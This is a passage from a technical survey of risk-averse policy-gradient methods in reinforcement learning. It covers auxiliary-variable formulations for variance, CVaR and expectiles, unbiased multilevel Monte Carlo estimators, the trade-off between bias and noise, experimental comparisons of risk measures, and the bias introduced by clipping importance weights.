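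The convergence proof requires both step sizes to shrink and b/a to approach zero. The ratio matters because the mean return changes by an amount proportional to b in each episode, so by the lag formula the lag is proportional to b/a. For example, with a = k^(−0.6) and b = 1/k at update k, b/a is about 0.06 after a thousand updates and 0.004 after a million. Under these conditions and some smoothness assumptions, Tamar and colleagues proved that the policy converges to a local optimum of the penalised objective. They used the same trackers to maximise the ratio of mean to standard deviation, assuming that the variance stays above some positive number.

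### One objective and one speed

The policy and the auxiliary variable don't need to be updated at different speeds when λ is fixed and the risk measure has a formula like those in the table. Both are then updated by gradient ascent on the same objective, so any lag between them changes the path of the optimization but not its stationary points.

Xie, Liu and colleagues used this idea in *A Block Coordinate Ascent Algorithm for Mean-Variance Optimization*, partly because methods with several speeds are sensitive to the choice of step sizes. They started from the identity z² = max over y of (2zy − y²), a simple case of Legendre–Fenchel duality, with z = μ + 1/(2λ). The result is equivalent to maximising

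y/λ − E[(G − y)²].

The best y is now μ + 1/(2λ) instead of μ. For a fixed y, the objective is the quadratic one of Kato and colleagues, with y as the target return. Here, however, the target changes with the policy, and it stays 1/(2λ) above the mean once y has reached its best value for the current policy.

After each episode, Xie and colleagues' algorithm adds β(2G + 1/λ − 2y) to y and then changes the policy in the direction (2yG − G²)S. They proved that with constant step sizes proportional to 1/√N, the expected squared length of the gradient is at most of order 1/√N after N episodes.

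The paper updates y first to keep the policy update unbiased, but this order introduces a bias because the new y already contains the return of the same episode. On average this adds 4β(E[G²S] − μ∇μ) to the policy update, which is the bias of the plug-in estimate from a batch of 1/(2β) episodes, or ten episodes when β = 0.05. The convergence guarantee still holds because the proof allows for a bias proportional to the step size. Using the old y for the policy would remove this bias but would add one more episode of lag. Replacing 2yG − G² with −(G − y)² would also make the noise much less sensitive to a constant added to all returns, as centring does for batches.

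An agent can also alternate between setting y to its best value for the current policy and finding the best policy for that y. A full round never lowers the original objective, because the new policy scores at least as high as the old one with the same y, and readjusting y cannot lower its score.

But alternating can get stuck. Suppose λ = 0.2 and the agent has two policies, one that always returns 0 and one that always returns 10. Starting from the first, it sets y = 0. The second policy then scores 10 − 0.2 · 10² = −10 and the first scores 0, so the agent keeps the first, although the second has a higher return and neither has any variance. If the agent could choose any certain return between 0 and 10, its return would rise by 1/(2λ) = 2.5 per round and reach 10 after four rounds.

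*Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) turned this alternation into a general method for CVaR, entropic risk and mean-variance objectives. For a fixed auxiliary variable, the method adds the total reward so far to the state, along with the current discount if rewards are discounted, and gives the transformed return as a single reward at the end of the episode. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the policy. The larger state also lets the policy respond to the reward it has already collected, which can matter, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis's two-step example showed.

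The method computes the auxiliary variable from the same batch it then uses to train the policy. With a simple policy gradient, this brings back the bias from multiplying terms from the same episode. Using a value from the previous batch would avoid this bias, but the value would lag by one update.

### Risk constraints and saddle points

With a fixed λ ≥ 0, the penalised problem is a plain maximisation over the policy and the auxiliary variable. This changes if the designer sets a limit on risk and lets the algorithm find λ. To maximise the mean return while keeping CVaR above a floor c, the algorithm looks for a saddle point of

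μ + λ(ν − E[max(ν − G, 0)]/α − c).

Updates to the policy and ν increase this expression while updates to λ decrease it, so no single number improves at every step. λ keeps rising as long as CVaR is below the floor, even if the policy has already started to raise CVaR, so λ can overshoot. A risk-seeking agent that earns a bonus for variance also faces a saddle-point problem, because its policy maximises a quantity that is a minimum over y.

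The usual remedy is to update λ slowest. Prashanth and Fu explain that λ is then almost constant during policy updates, while λ itself changes as though the policy had almost settled. In *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014) updated ν fastest, the policy next and λ slowest. They proved convergence to a local saddle point for both continuous and discrete returns. The error in ν disappears as the step sizes shrink, so the number of episodes per update doesn't have to grow, unlike when the quantile is estimated afresh from each batch.

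They also gave versions that learn a critic and add the difference between ν and the total cost so far to the state. With ν fixed, the shortfall at the end of the episode is then an ordinary final cost, which the critic can predict from any earlier point. This avoids the trouble other CVaR methods have with critics.

Prashanth's algorithm that uses one episode per update changes ν, the policy, λ and a running average of the CVaR formula at four different speeds. It uses the running average to check whether the policy meets the constraint. For step sizes of the form k^(−p), the theory requires p to be above 0.5 and at most 1, which leaves little room for four different speeds. With p set to 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 1, each variable moves only about eight times as fast as the next one after a million updates.

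The constraint check needs the value of the risk as well as its gradient, and an inaccurate auxiliary variable overstates that risk. Any y other than μ overstates the variance by (μ − y)², and any ν other than a quantile understates CVaR. The agent may therefore act as if it had broken a limit that it meets. Choosing ν to maximise the formula on the same batch used to evaluate it gives the batch CVaR, which is too high on average and so understates the risk.

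### Expectiles and shortfall risk

Some risk measures are the value of an auxiliary variable that optimises an objective, rather than the objective's value at that point. The expectile, for example, is the number e that minimises an asymmetric squared error, which gives squared distances weight κ for returns above e and 1 − κ for returns below it. It equals the mean when κ = 0.5 and becomes more risk-averse as κ decreases. For the returns −10, 4, 6, 8 and 12 and κ = 0.2, the expectile is −1.25. The weighted shortfall of the one return below it, 0.8 × 8.75, equals the weighted total excess of the other four, 0.2 × 35.

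Holding e fixed doesn't give the gradient of the expectile, because the movement of e is exactly what the agent wants to know. But e also satisfies E[ℓ(G − e)] = 0, where ℓ(x) is κx for positive x and (1 − κ)x otherwise. Differentiating this equation gives

∇e = E[ℓ(G − e)S] / E[ℓ′(G − e)].

Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) derived this gradient in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, using costs instead of returns. The same steps work for shortfall risk, where ℓ can be any suitable increasing function and the right-hand side of the equation can be any fixed number.

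They compute the expectile e from a batch and then use it in averages over the same batch to estimate the gradient, which makes the estimate biased. For returns of 0 and 1, the expectile is a ratio of two linear functions of the success probability p, so no fixed number of episodes can remove the bias for all distributions. But the bias can be small. In the 0/1 example with p = 0.25 and κ = 0.2, the true gradient is 0.379, and the estimate averages 0.320 with two episodes and 0.393 with ten.

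Patel and colleagues proved that if the costs, scores and cost density are bounded, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is at most a constant divided by the number of episodes in the batch. Their algorithm makes N updates with √N episodes each, and the expected squared length of the gradient is then of order 1/√N. Reaching a squared length of ε takes about 1/ε² updates and 1/ε³ episodes. Ignoring constants, ε = 0.01 requires a million episodes, compared with 10,000 for the variance method of Xie and colleagues.

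The two results concern different objectives, but the gap between them comes from the bias. The variance method needs only one episode per update because unbiased errors average out over many updates, while each expectile batch must be large enough to make the bias small. The proof bounds the bias only through the mean squared error, so a bound that treated bias and noise separately might allow smaller batches. In a four-state test problem with a known solution, batches of 64 were enough to find the best policy at every expectile level that Patel and colleagues tried.

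The agent can also avoid the batch by tracking e. If the expectile is the whole objective, the agent can drop the denominator too, because the denominator always lies between κ and 1 − κ and affects only the step length. Then ℓ(G − e)S from one episode is enough, as long as e stays close to its correct value.

### Penalising the variance of single rewards

Another line of work changes what the variance measures. In *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) penalise the variance of single rewards instead of the variance of the return. They call this the reward volatility. It is the variance of the reward r at a time step drawn at random from an endless episode, where each step is γ times as likely as the one before and γ is the discount factor. The mean of r is (1 − γ)μ.

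They proved that

Var(G) ≤ Var(r)/(1 − γ)².

Lowering the volatility lowers an upper bound on the variance of the return, because (1 − γ)G is a weighted average of the rewards in an episode, and the squared deviation of an average is never more than the average squared deviation.

This limit can be very loose. If rewards at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, the true variance is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the limit, or 1/199 of it when γ = 0.99. An agent that used the limit to guarantee a given mean-variance score would also have to multiply the penalty weight by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the same γ.

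The advantage is that the volatility is an average over steps. It has an ordinary Bellman equation, so value functions and standard policy-gradient methods work. The remaining difficulty is that the penalised reward, r − λ(r − (1 − γ)μ)², depends on the policy's own mean. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this dependence with an auxiliary variable y. Their method sets y to the average reward per step under the current policy and then trains the policy with the reward

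r − λr² + 2λry.

For a fixed y this is an ordinary reward, so any standard algorithm can maximise it. The alternation never lowers the objective if both steps are exact. In their main experiments, however, Zhang and colleagues set y to the average of recent rewards and took one training step at a time. The method can also learn from stored experience without probability ratios for whole episodes, because it only needs to recompute the reward of each stored step when y changes.

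Double sampling hardly matters here. Bisi and colleagues note that an unbiased estimate of the volatility needs three separate sets of episodes, one for the rewards and two for the squared mean. The gradient needs less than this, and if all episodes have the same length, one independent estimate of the mean is enough, just as the leave-one-out mean is enough for the variance of the return.

The main objection is that the volatility doesn't measure uncertainty about the return. If the environment and the policy are both deterministic, every episode has the same return, but the volatility is positive unless all the rewards are equal. Bisi and colleagues present this as a strength. A trader judged on daily results may want to avoid large swings even if they cancel out by the end of the year. In their example, two deterministic policies both have zero return variance, but one has 100 times the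 volatility of the other.

The variance of single rewards can rise while the variance of the return stays the same, which Luo and colleagues consider a flaw for an agent that cares only about the total. On the safe route through their maze, the agent takes ten steps before it receives the goal reward. Raising that reward from 10 to 20 leaves the return variance at zero but raises the variance of single rewards from 10 to about 36.4.

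This can change which policy is best. With a goal reward of 20, the safe route earns 0.91 per step on average, so its score is 0.91 − 36.4λ. An agent that wanders without reaching the goal receives −1 at every step, with no variance, and scores −1. Wandering therefore scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.052. The modified reward of Zhang and colleagues has the same effect during training. If λ = 0.1 and the agent has not yet found the goal, so that y = −1, the modified reward is −24 for reaching the goal and −0.9 for an ordinary step. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the modified reward kept the agent away from the goal. A less noisy gradient wouldn't fix this, because wandering scores higher on the objective itself at such values of λ.

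## Can a random batch size remove the bias altogether?

A random number of episodes can give an unbiased estimate of the CVaR gradient, although no fixed number does. Blanchet and Glynn described the method in 2015, and *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo* (Blanchet, Glynn and Pei, 2019) extended it to quantiles and other quantities. It is a form of multilevel Monte Carlo, which combines many inaccurate estimates that take little computation with a few accurate ones that take much more.

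### The algorithm

To estimate a gradient, the agent takes these steps:

1. Draw a random level J from 1, 2, 3 and so on. Level j has probability pⱼ, and higher levels are rarer.
2. Run n₀ · 2^J episodes with the current policy, where n₀ is a small number such as ten.
3. Compute an ordinary batch estimate of the gradient three times: from the full batch, from its first half and from its second half.
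4. Subtract the average of the two half-batch estimates from the full-batch estimate, and divide the difference by the probability of the level drawn.
5. Add the estimate from the first n₀ episodes alone.

Let A(n) be the average of the batch estimate from n episodes. At level j, the difference in step 4 averages A(n₀2ʲ) − A(n₀2ʲ⁻¹), which is the change in bias when the batch doubles. The agent sees this difference only with probability pⱼ, but dividing by pⱼ makes up for that. The average of the result is therefore

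A(n₀) + [A(2n₀) − A(n₀)] + [A(4n₀) − A(2n₀)] + …

Each term cancels part of the next, leaving only the limit of A(n) as n grows. If the bias of the batch estimate goes to zero as the batch grows, this limit is the true gradient.

The table applies this to the earlier example of uniform returns with α = 0.1. The batch estimate here uses the next return above the tail as its baseline. The smallest batch has ten episodes, and the estimate averages 0.0758 at that size. Each level is 0.42 times as likely as the one before.

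| Level | Episodes | Probability | Average batch estimate | Average difference | Difference divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.58 | 0.0628 | −0.0130 | −0.022 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.244 | 0.0552 | −0.0076 | −0.031 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.102 | 0.0510 | −0.0041 | −0.040 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.043 | 0.0489 | −0.0022 | −0.050 |
| Limit | | | 0.0467 | | |

This is consistent with the degree criterion, by which the average of anything computed from n episodes is a polynomial of degree at most n in the mixing probability w. Here the number of episodes has no upper limit, so the average is an infinite sum of polynomials of increasing degree. Such a sum can equal a function that is not a polynomial, just as 1 + w + w² + … equals 1/(1 − w). If a program caps the level, the criterion applies again and some bias returns.

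### When are the noise and the cost finite?

Rare levels need large batches, and dividing by a small probability magnifies their noise. Suppose each level is ρ times as likely as the one before, and the average squared difference shrinks as n^(−s) when the batch grows. Each further level then contributes 2ρ times as much to the expected number of episodes, and 2^(−s)/ρ times as much to the noise. Both totals are finite if

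2^(−s) < ρ < 1/2.

Such a ρ exists only if s is greater than 1.

Subtracting the average of both halves, instead of just one half, makes s larger. The simplest example is estimating μ² by squaring a batch mean. If the two halves have means A and B, the difference is

((A + B)/2)² − (A² + B²)/2 = −(A − B)²/4.

The gap between A and B is of order n^(−1/2), so this difference is of order 1/n and s = 2. Subtracting only A² would leave a difference of order n^(−1/2), so s = 1. The same cancellation occurs for any sufficiently smooth function of an expectation.

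Quantiles are less smooth, and Blanchet and colleagues proved that s is about 3/2 for them if the density at the quantile is positive and the distribution is smooth nearby. When returns and scores are bounded, the CVaR policy gradient should have the same rate, because the difference comes only from errors in the estimated quantile. If the quantile were known, the estimate would be a plain average and the difference would be exactly zero. Any ρ between 0.354 and 0.5 then gives an unbiased CVaR gradient with finite noise and finite expected computation. The table uses 0.42, which Blanchet and colleagues recommend because it minimises a bound on the product of noise and computation.

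The variance is finite but can still be large. With ρ = 0.42 and n₀ = 10, an update takes about 73 episodes on average, but the estimate added in step 5 uses only ten of them. Even if the differences added no noise, the result would have roughly seven times the variance of an ordinary estimate from 73 episodes. Averaging the small-batch estimate over every block of ten in the batch would reduce this ratio to about 2.7 without introducing bias.

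The rare levels also cause practical problems. About one update in 430 needs at least 2,560 episodes, and at that level the program multiplies the difference by about 750. The batch size has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so parallel workers may sometimes wait a long time for one update. Many deep reinforcement learning programs also clip unusually large gradients, which here would tend to shrink the rare updates that remove the bias.

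Blanchet and colleagues tested their method on a linear regression of air pollution in Beijing, using random subsamples of at least 2,048 of the 43,824 data points. Over 10,000 repetitions, the average of their estimates of the lowest achievable error settled close to the correct value, while the average from fixed-size subsamples stayed too low. Their estimates were noisier at first, and both averages took about 2,500 repetitions to settle. This test favours an unbiased method because it averages thousands of estimates of one fixed quantity. An agent in training changes its policy after every estimate, so noise can average out only across updates to different policies.

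### CVaR over a fixed set of examples

Levy and colleagues adapted the method to supervised learning, where the aim is to reduce a model's average loss on the worst fraction α of its training examples. They did not assume a positive density at the quantile, so they could guarantee only s = 1, and no ρ satisfies both conditions in that case. They set ρ = 1/2, so that every level adds about equally to the computation and to the bound on the noise, and capped the level. Both totals then grow only with the logarithm of the largest batch size n.

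The expected number of examples per estimate is n₀(1 + log₂(n/n₀)), which is 110 when n₀ = 10 and n = 10,240. The estimate has exactly the same average as an ordinary estimate from 10,240 examples, so Levy and colleagues removed the bias relative to a large-batch objective, but not relative to the true CVaR. Their bound on the bias of the batch value shows how large n must be.

For convex losses, they proved that this method comes within ε of the best CVaR after on the order of 1/(αε²) gradient evaluations, and that no method can do better in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors in both results. Their guarantee for the dual method, which trains an auxiliary variable for the quantile alongside the model, requires on the order of 1/(α²ε²) evaluations. At α = 0.05 the two guarantees differ by a factor of 20, though constants could change this in practice.

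Ordinary batches need about 1/(αε⁴) evaluations in the worst case, because every step must use a batch large enough to make the bias small. But if the losses are smooth and the bias falls quickly with the batch size, ordinary batches can also achieve 1/(αε²), so random batch sizes have no theoretical advantage on these easier problems.

Levy and colleagues did not use such a problem in their experiments. They trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, using ImageNet photographs and a mixture of 60,000 handwritten MNIST digits with 600 typed ones. They compared how long each method took to come within 2% of the best training loss. They gave detailed times for an objective related to CVaR and reported similar results for the others. On ImageNet, batches of 50 to 5,000 needed five passes through the data, batches of ten needed seven, and the full-batch method needed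 180. The debiased method with n₀ = 10 did not reach the target on either dataset before the experiment ended.

The paper attributes this failure to noise. It also finds that bias is negligible with ordinary batches of ten, which fits the ImageNet results better than the digit results, where such batches also missed the target. Larger values of n₀ might have helped the debiased method, since the noise bound falls as n₀ rises. Still, a tuned ordinary batch was clearly the better choice in these tests. The models that minimised the batch objective were also closer to the true optimum than the bounds on the bias suggested.

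### What changes when the policy produces the data?

Levy and colleagues draw their training examples from a fixed distribution. *Gradient-based optimisation of the conditional-value-at-risk* (Ganesh and Nobile, 2022) studies a similar setting in engineering, where the design variables change the output of a simulated physical system but not the distribution of its random inputs. A policy, by contrast, changes the probabilities of the episodes, so its gradient estimate is a weighted sum of scores.

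The telescoping argument still works because it holds for any function of a batch of independent samples, and the episodes are independent as long as the policy stays fixed until the batch is complete. However, the noise bound of Levy and colleagues does not carry over, because it relies on weights that add up to one and on gradients of individual losses.

A random batch size can work badly when a task has only two possible returns. Suppose an episode earns 0 for failure and 1 for success, α is 0.1 and the failure probability p is 0.09. If more than 10% of a batch fails, the CVaR gradient estimate is exactly zero. Otherwise, in a large batch, it is usually close to the true gradient, −∇p/α. Even with 640 episodes, about one batch in six has more than 10% failures. The estimates from the full batch and its halves therefore often differ by about as much as the gradient, and dividing by the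 probability of the level magnifies the difference. The differences become reliably small only with several thousand episodes, and the closer p is to α, the larger the batch must be. In the supervised setting, one more failure in the batch changes the weights only slightly, so the estimate doesn't jump in this way.

A sharp cut-off also makes multilevel methods less efficient in the engineering problem, where they would have to estimate directly whether an output lies in the tail. Ganesh and Nobile instead estimate a smoother quantity, the average excess over a threshold, at many thresholds, then fit a curve through the results and differentiate it. A policy-gradient method might use similar smoothing, but it would have to control the added bias.

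The complexity guarantee is also limited to convex losses, and the objective of a neural-network policy is generally not convex.

### Uses in reinforcement learning

As of late 2026, no published method appears to apply this estimator to the policy gradient of CVaR or of a variance penalty. It is hardly needed for the variance, since the leave-one-out estimate is already unbiased with two episodes.

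The closest application is *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which an agent maximises a concave function of several expected returns. The gradient contains this function's derivatives at the unknown expected returns, and estimating those returns with batch averages biases the gradient. The paper bounds this bias at order B^(−1/2) for B episodes when the derivatives are only Lipschitz continuous, meaning they change at a bounded rate. To reduce the bias, it uses a random level with ρ = 1/2 and a cap, as Levy and colleagues do, but it subtracts the estimate from the first half only. The mean-variance objective is also a function of expected values, μ and E[G²], but it falls outside this setting because it is convex in μ, not concave.

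*Efficient Learning for Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes via Multilevel Monte Carlo* (2025) uses Blanchet and Glynn's original estimator to learn values. It estimates −τ log E[exp(−Q/τ)], where Q is an action's value and τ is a positive constant. This quantity has the same form as entropic risk. The proof relies on Q being bounded, which keeps the expectation inside the logarithm away from zero. Under the same condition, the gradient of entropic risk is a smooth ratio of expectations, so entropic risk may suit this method better than CVaR does.

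Several actor-critic methods use random batch sizes to correct a different bias, caused by correlation between consecutive states in one continuing run. *Beyond Exponentially Fast Mixing in Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is an early example. *A Sharper Global Convergence Analysis for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the estimator has the same order of bias as an average over T samples but uses only about log T samples on average. The estimator also removes the need to know how quickly the starting state's influence fades. *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) proves bounds in which the squared bias falls as 1/T and the noise grows as log T. *Hierarchical Multilevel Monte Carlo for Order-Optimal Neural Actor-Critic in Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) nests two such estimators to also reduce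 the error from an incompletely trained critic. These methods show that random batch sizes can work within policy-gradient algorithms, but they don't address the bias of a risk measure.

### Removing most of the bias with a fixed batch

The half-batch difference can also reduce bias without a random level. If the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, halving the batch doubles it, so the agent can cancel most of it by doubling the full-batch estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-batch estimates. In the uniform example with 40 episodes, this changes the average estimate from 0.0552 to 0.0476, compared with a true gradient of 0.0467. The correction adds the same difference as the random method but doesn't divide it by a small probability.

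*What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) develops a more general version for training language models on the upper tail of their rewards. The direct estimate from m sampled answers has a bias of order 1/m. Combining estimates from sub-batches of several sizes, with weights that cancel the leading error terms, reduces the bias to order 1/mᵏ for any fixed k. The variance stays of order 1/m, although the constants depend on k. The proof assumes that the upper tail of the rewards follows a normal distribution. Li and colleagues recommend the correction mainly when the batches are large enough for the smaller bias to outweigh the larger constants.

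## Which hurts training more, bias or noise?

Most ways of removing bias make the gradient noisier or the training slower. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bias and noise each build up over many updates.

Suppose the objective near its best point is −½θ², so that the true gradient is −θ. Each update adds η times an estimate with bias b and noise variance σ². After many updates, θ fluctuates around b instead of 0, with a variance of about ησ²/2. On average the objective then falls short of its maximum by about

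b²/2 + ησ²/4.

A smaller step size η reduces the noise term but not the bias term. With b = 0.1 and σ = 3, the noise term is 45 times as large as the bias term when η = 0.1, but less than half as large when η = 0.001. The smaller step size needs about a hundred times as many updates, so noise should matter more than bias in short training runs and less in long ones.

Research outside risk-averse training gives examples of harm from both bias and noise. *Bayesian Experimental Design via Score Matching* (2026) trains policies to choose informative experiments. The noise largely averaged out over the updates, so bias limited the final policy, and estimators with more bias tended to produce worse policies. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, studied the ratio of the ordinary policy gradient's noise to the squared length of the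 true gradient. This ratio typically rises as the policy approaches an optimum, and in some cases grows so large that training can become unstable and the policy can collapse.

### Nine measures in four tasks

The broadest evidence on risk penalties comes from the 2025 comparison by Luo and colleagues, who trained agents to maximise μ − λ · risk, using nine measures of variability for the risk term. In each task, one region or route adds noise to the reward without lowering its average. A risk-averse agent should avoid it, so the experimenters could count how often each agent did.

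In three tasks, they used REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, with a learned baseline for the mean return. In HalfCheetah, they used PPO, which makes several updates from each batch and limits how much each update can change the policy. They split batches for double sampling, set α = 0.2 for CVaR deviation, and averaged every result over ten random seeds.

| Task | Episodes per update | Source of risk | Most successful measures | Measures that struggled |
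|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 50 | One square on the shorter route | CVaR deviation, Gini deviation, mean deviation, semideviation | Variance, semivariance |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 30 | Landing on the right half: noise with standard deviation 100 | The same four | Mean-median deviation, standard deviation |
| InvertedPendulum (balance a pole on a cart) | 30 | Cart positions above 0.01: standard deviation 10 per step | The same four, with Gini deviation slightly slower | Variance, semivariance, standard deviation, mean-median deviation |
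| HalfCheetah (run with a two-legged robot) | 12 | Positions below −0.5: standard deviation 50 per step | Quantile range, then Gini deviation and CVaR deviation | Variance, semivariance |

In LunarLander, agents trained with the four successful measures landed on the safe side more than 80% of the time. The rate stayed below 60% with the standard deviation or the mean-median deviation. In HalfCheetah, agents trained with any measure except variance and semivariance also earned a higher average return than PPO without a risk penalty.

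The maze experiment used four kinds of noise: normal, uniform, long-tailed, and a mixture with rare extreme values. Seven of the nine measures led the agent to the safe route, but how well some of them worked depended on the type of noise. The standard deviation worked well only when the noise was normal or close to it. With the quantile range, the agent learned slowly under the mixture, whose extreme values lay outside the two quantiles the range compares.

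Luo and colleagues also varied the learning rate and λ in the maze with normal noise. CVaR deviation, mean deviation and semideviation worked over the widest range of learning rates, although most measures had similar ranges. CVaR deviation and semideviation also worked over the widest range of λ, followed by Gini deviation, while the quantile range was extremely sensitive to λ. The researchers had trouble finding any suitable settings for variance and semivariance.

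Variance and semivariance had by far the noisiest gradients in this maze. Among the other measures, the quantile range and the standard deviation were relatively noisy early in training, while the mean deviation and the semideviation had little noise throughout.

Variance did badly even though splitting the batch makes its gradient estimate exactly unbiased, while CVaR deviation was among the most reliable measures despite its biased estimate. This suggests that noise may hurt training more than bias.

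### The earlier experiment with Gini deviation

The 2023 maze experiment by Luo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Raising the goal reward from 20 to 40 hurt the variance method, but Gini deviation worked at both values. At 40, the variance agent's problem was that it failed to reach the goal at all, not that it took the risky route.

Failing to reach the goal is what the variance penalty itself can encourage. An agent that wanders until the 100-step limit has a discounted return of about −95, and one that takes the safe route to a goal worth 20 has a return of about 10. Let D = 105 be the gap, and suppose the agent succeeds with probability p and otherwise wanders. Its mean return rises by D for each unit of p, and its variance is D²p(1 − p). The derivative of the objective with respect to p is therefore

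D − λD²(1 − 2p).

With λ = 1, the value used for the variance method, this is negative whenever p is below about 0.495. Below that success rate, an agent improves its objective by succeeding less often, because rare successes increase the variance, so even an exact gradient would lead it away from the goal.

For Gini deviation, the derivative is D(1 − λ(1 − 2p)). With the chosen λ of 1.2, it is negative only when p is below about 0.083, regardless of the goal's value, so an untrained agent is much less likely to get stuck.

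The trap doesn't fully explain why the variance method got worse at 40, since the threshold hardly moves. But at the same p, the penalty's pull away from the goal is about 40% stronger, and its random errors are also about 40% larger if they scale with the squared gap. The paper's appendix lists only one learning rate and one λ per method for the maze, so the variance method does not appear to have been retuned for the larger reward.

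### Why these results don't isolate noise

Neither study varied bias or noise while holding the other fixed. Each change of measure also changed the objective, the estimator, λ and sometimes the learning rate.

The labels "biased" and "unbiased" also do not match the size of the errors. The next table shows the percentage by which the average estimate in the 2025 comparison is too small, assuming that returns are normally distributed and the policy parameter is their standard deviation. The percentages are calculated from the published formulas, assuming that the mean-deviation method uses half of each batch for its leave-one-out means. The figures for 12 episodes apply to the first update on a batch, before any episodes are reused.

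| Measure | Published label | 12 episodes | 30 episodes | 50 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Unbiased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gini deviation | Unbiased | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Mean deviation | Unbiased | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| CVaR deviation | Biased | 14% | 5% | 3% |

Gini deviation has more bias than CVaR deviation here because the program used the largest return in the batch as its upper bound. The CVaR error is smaller than in earlier examples partly because α is larger and partly because the program interpolated between two returns to find the quantile, which offsets some of the shrinkage.

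These biases mainly weaken the penalty, and a designer who tunes λ by trial and error will compensate for that without noticing. The good results for CVaR deviation and Gini deviation are therefore evidence that a bias of this size and kind does little harm. Levy and colleagues found the same with small batches in image classification. None of these results show whether a bias that reverses the gradient would also do little harm.

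There is also reason to doubt that noise alone made the variance fail. The gradient of the standard deviation σ is the variance gradient divided by 2σ. If both estimates come from the same episodes, the division reduces the gradient and its noise by roughly the same factor. Yet the standard deviation worked well in the maze with normal noise, where the variance did not. The semideviation succeeded in all four versions of the maze, although its gradient is likewise the semivariance gradient divided by twice the semideviation.

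The size of the penalty may explain the difference. With normal noise, an agent that always crosses the random square once has σ = 20. Penalising σ with the chosen λ = 0.7 then gives the same gradient as penalising the variance with λ = 0.7/40 = 0.0175. But Luo and colleagues used λ = 0.1 for variance, the smallest value they tried in the maze. This made the variance penalty nearly six times as strong as the standard deviation penalty that worked, and its noise was larger by the same factor. They also used a learning rate of 0.0001 for variance, a tenth of the rate for most other measures, which reduces the harm from noise but slows learning.

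The mismatch is worse in InvertedPendulum. Each step with the pole upright earns 1, and each step in the noisy region adds 100 to the variance of the return. With λ = 0.2, again the smallest value tried, each noisy step lowers the score by 20. An agent that spends more than one step in twenty in the noisy region would score higher by letting the pole fall immediately. Under Gini deviation with λ = 0.6, a hundred noisy steps lower the score by only about 34 in total, so keeping the pole up is still better. All nine measures had the same learning rate in this task, but that doesn't make their penalties comparable.

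The measurements of gradient noise have the same problem with units. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the variance of the Gini gradient estimate by 100 and the variance of the variance gradient estimate by 10,000, although neither estimate becomes less accurate relative to its true gradient. A fair comparison would divide the noise by the squared length of the true gradient, as Han and Yang do. It would also use the same policies for every measure, because different policies produce different distributions of returns.

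Some of the noise was also avoidable, because the variance estimates used raw squared returns. If all 50 episodes in a batch end with a return of −95, a centred estimate of the variance gradient is exactly zero. The uncentred estimate from a split batch multiplies a random combination of scores by about 9,000. Even at λ = 0.1, scores that carry no information about risk get weights in the hundreds. A fair test of the variance objective would use the leave-one-out estimate and a much wider range of λ.

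### Reusing episodes adds another bias

Collecting episodes takes a lot of resources, so many algorithms use each batch for several updates. After the first update, the episodes come from an older policy. The usual correction is the importance weight ρ, the same probability ratio used for logged data.

The ratio ρ is a product over all the actions in the episode, so small changes compound. Over 500 actions, ρ is about 145 if the policy has made each action 1% more likely, and about 0.007 if it has made each 1% less likely. A few episodes can therefore dominate the estimate.

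Luo and colleagues capped ρ at a fixed value ζ in HalfCheetah. In the 2023 maze, they made up to ten updates from each batch, used only episodes with ρ between 0.5 and 1.5, and stopped early if fewer than 60% qualified. Both methods reduce noise but introduce bias.

With a cap, the estimate loses the part of each weight above ζ. If h is the weight that the risk measure puts on the score, the bias is

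−E[max(ρ − ζ, 0) h S],

where the average is over episodes from the old policy. As *AIS* (2026) notes for the ordinary policy gradient, this error vanishes as the cap rises.

Clipping also generally makes the average of ρS nonzero. Most of the earlier remedies rely on this average being zero, as it is with exact weights, because adding a constant to h then has no effect on average.

In the 0/1 example, suppose the old policy earned 1 with probability 0.25 and the current one earns it with probability 0.4. The exact weights are 1.6 after a return of 1 and 0.8 after a return of 0, so a cap of 1.2 changes only the first. The true variance gradient is 0.2. If the agent knows the mean return, the capped estimates average 0.11 with centring and 0.15 without it. If the possible returns are 10 and 11 instead, the true gradient and the centred average stay the same, but the uncentred estimate averages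 27.2. The uncentred estimate includes an extra constant, −μ², which adds only noise when the weights are exact but adds bias when they are clipped.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) bounds the bias from clipping the ratio for a single choice to between 1 − c and 1 + c. Only the part of each change in probability that exceeds c times the old probability contributes to the bound. With c = 0.2, the bound for the centred estimate in this example is 0.09, which equals the error.

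Where the algorithm applies the cap also matters. In HalfCheetah, the risk term used one clipped weight per episode, while PPO clips each action's ratio separately for the mean return. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) analyses a related test, which uses data from an old policy to check whether a new one is too costly. If the test clips the weight of the whole episode, the discarded weight bounds the bias. If it clips every step, increases and decreases can no longer offset each other, and part of the bias can remain however much data the test uses. With a per-step cap of 1, the test cannot detect any of the new policy's additional cost.

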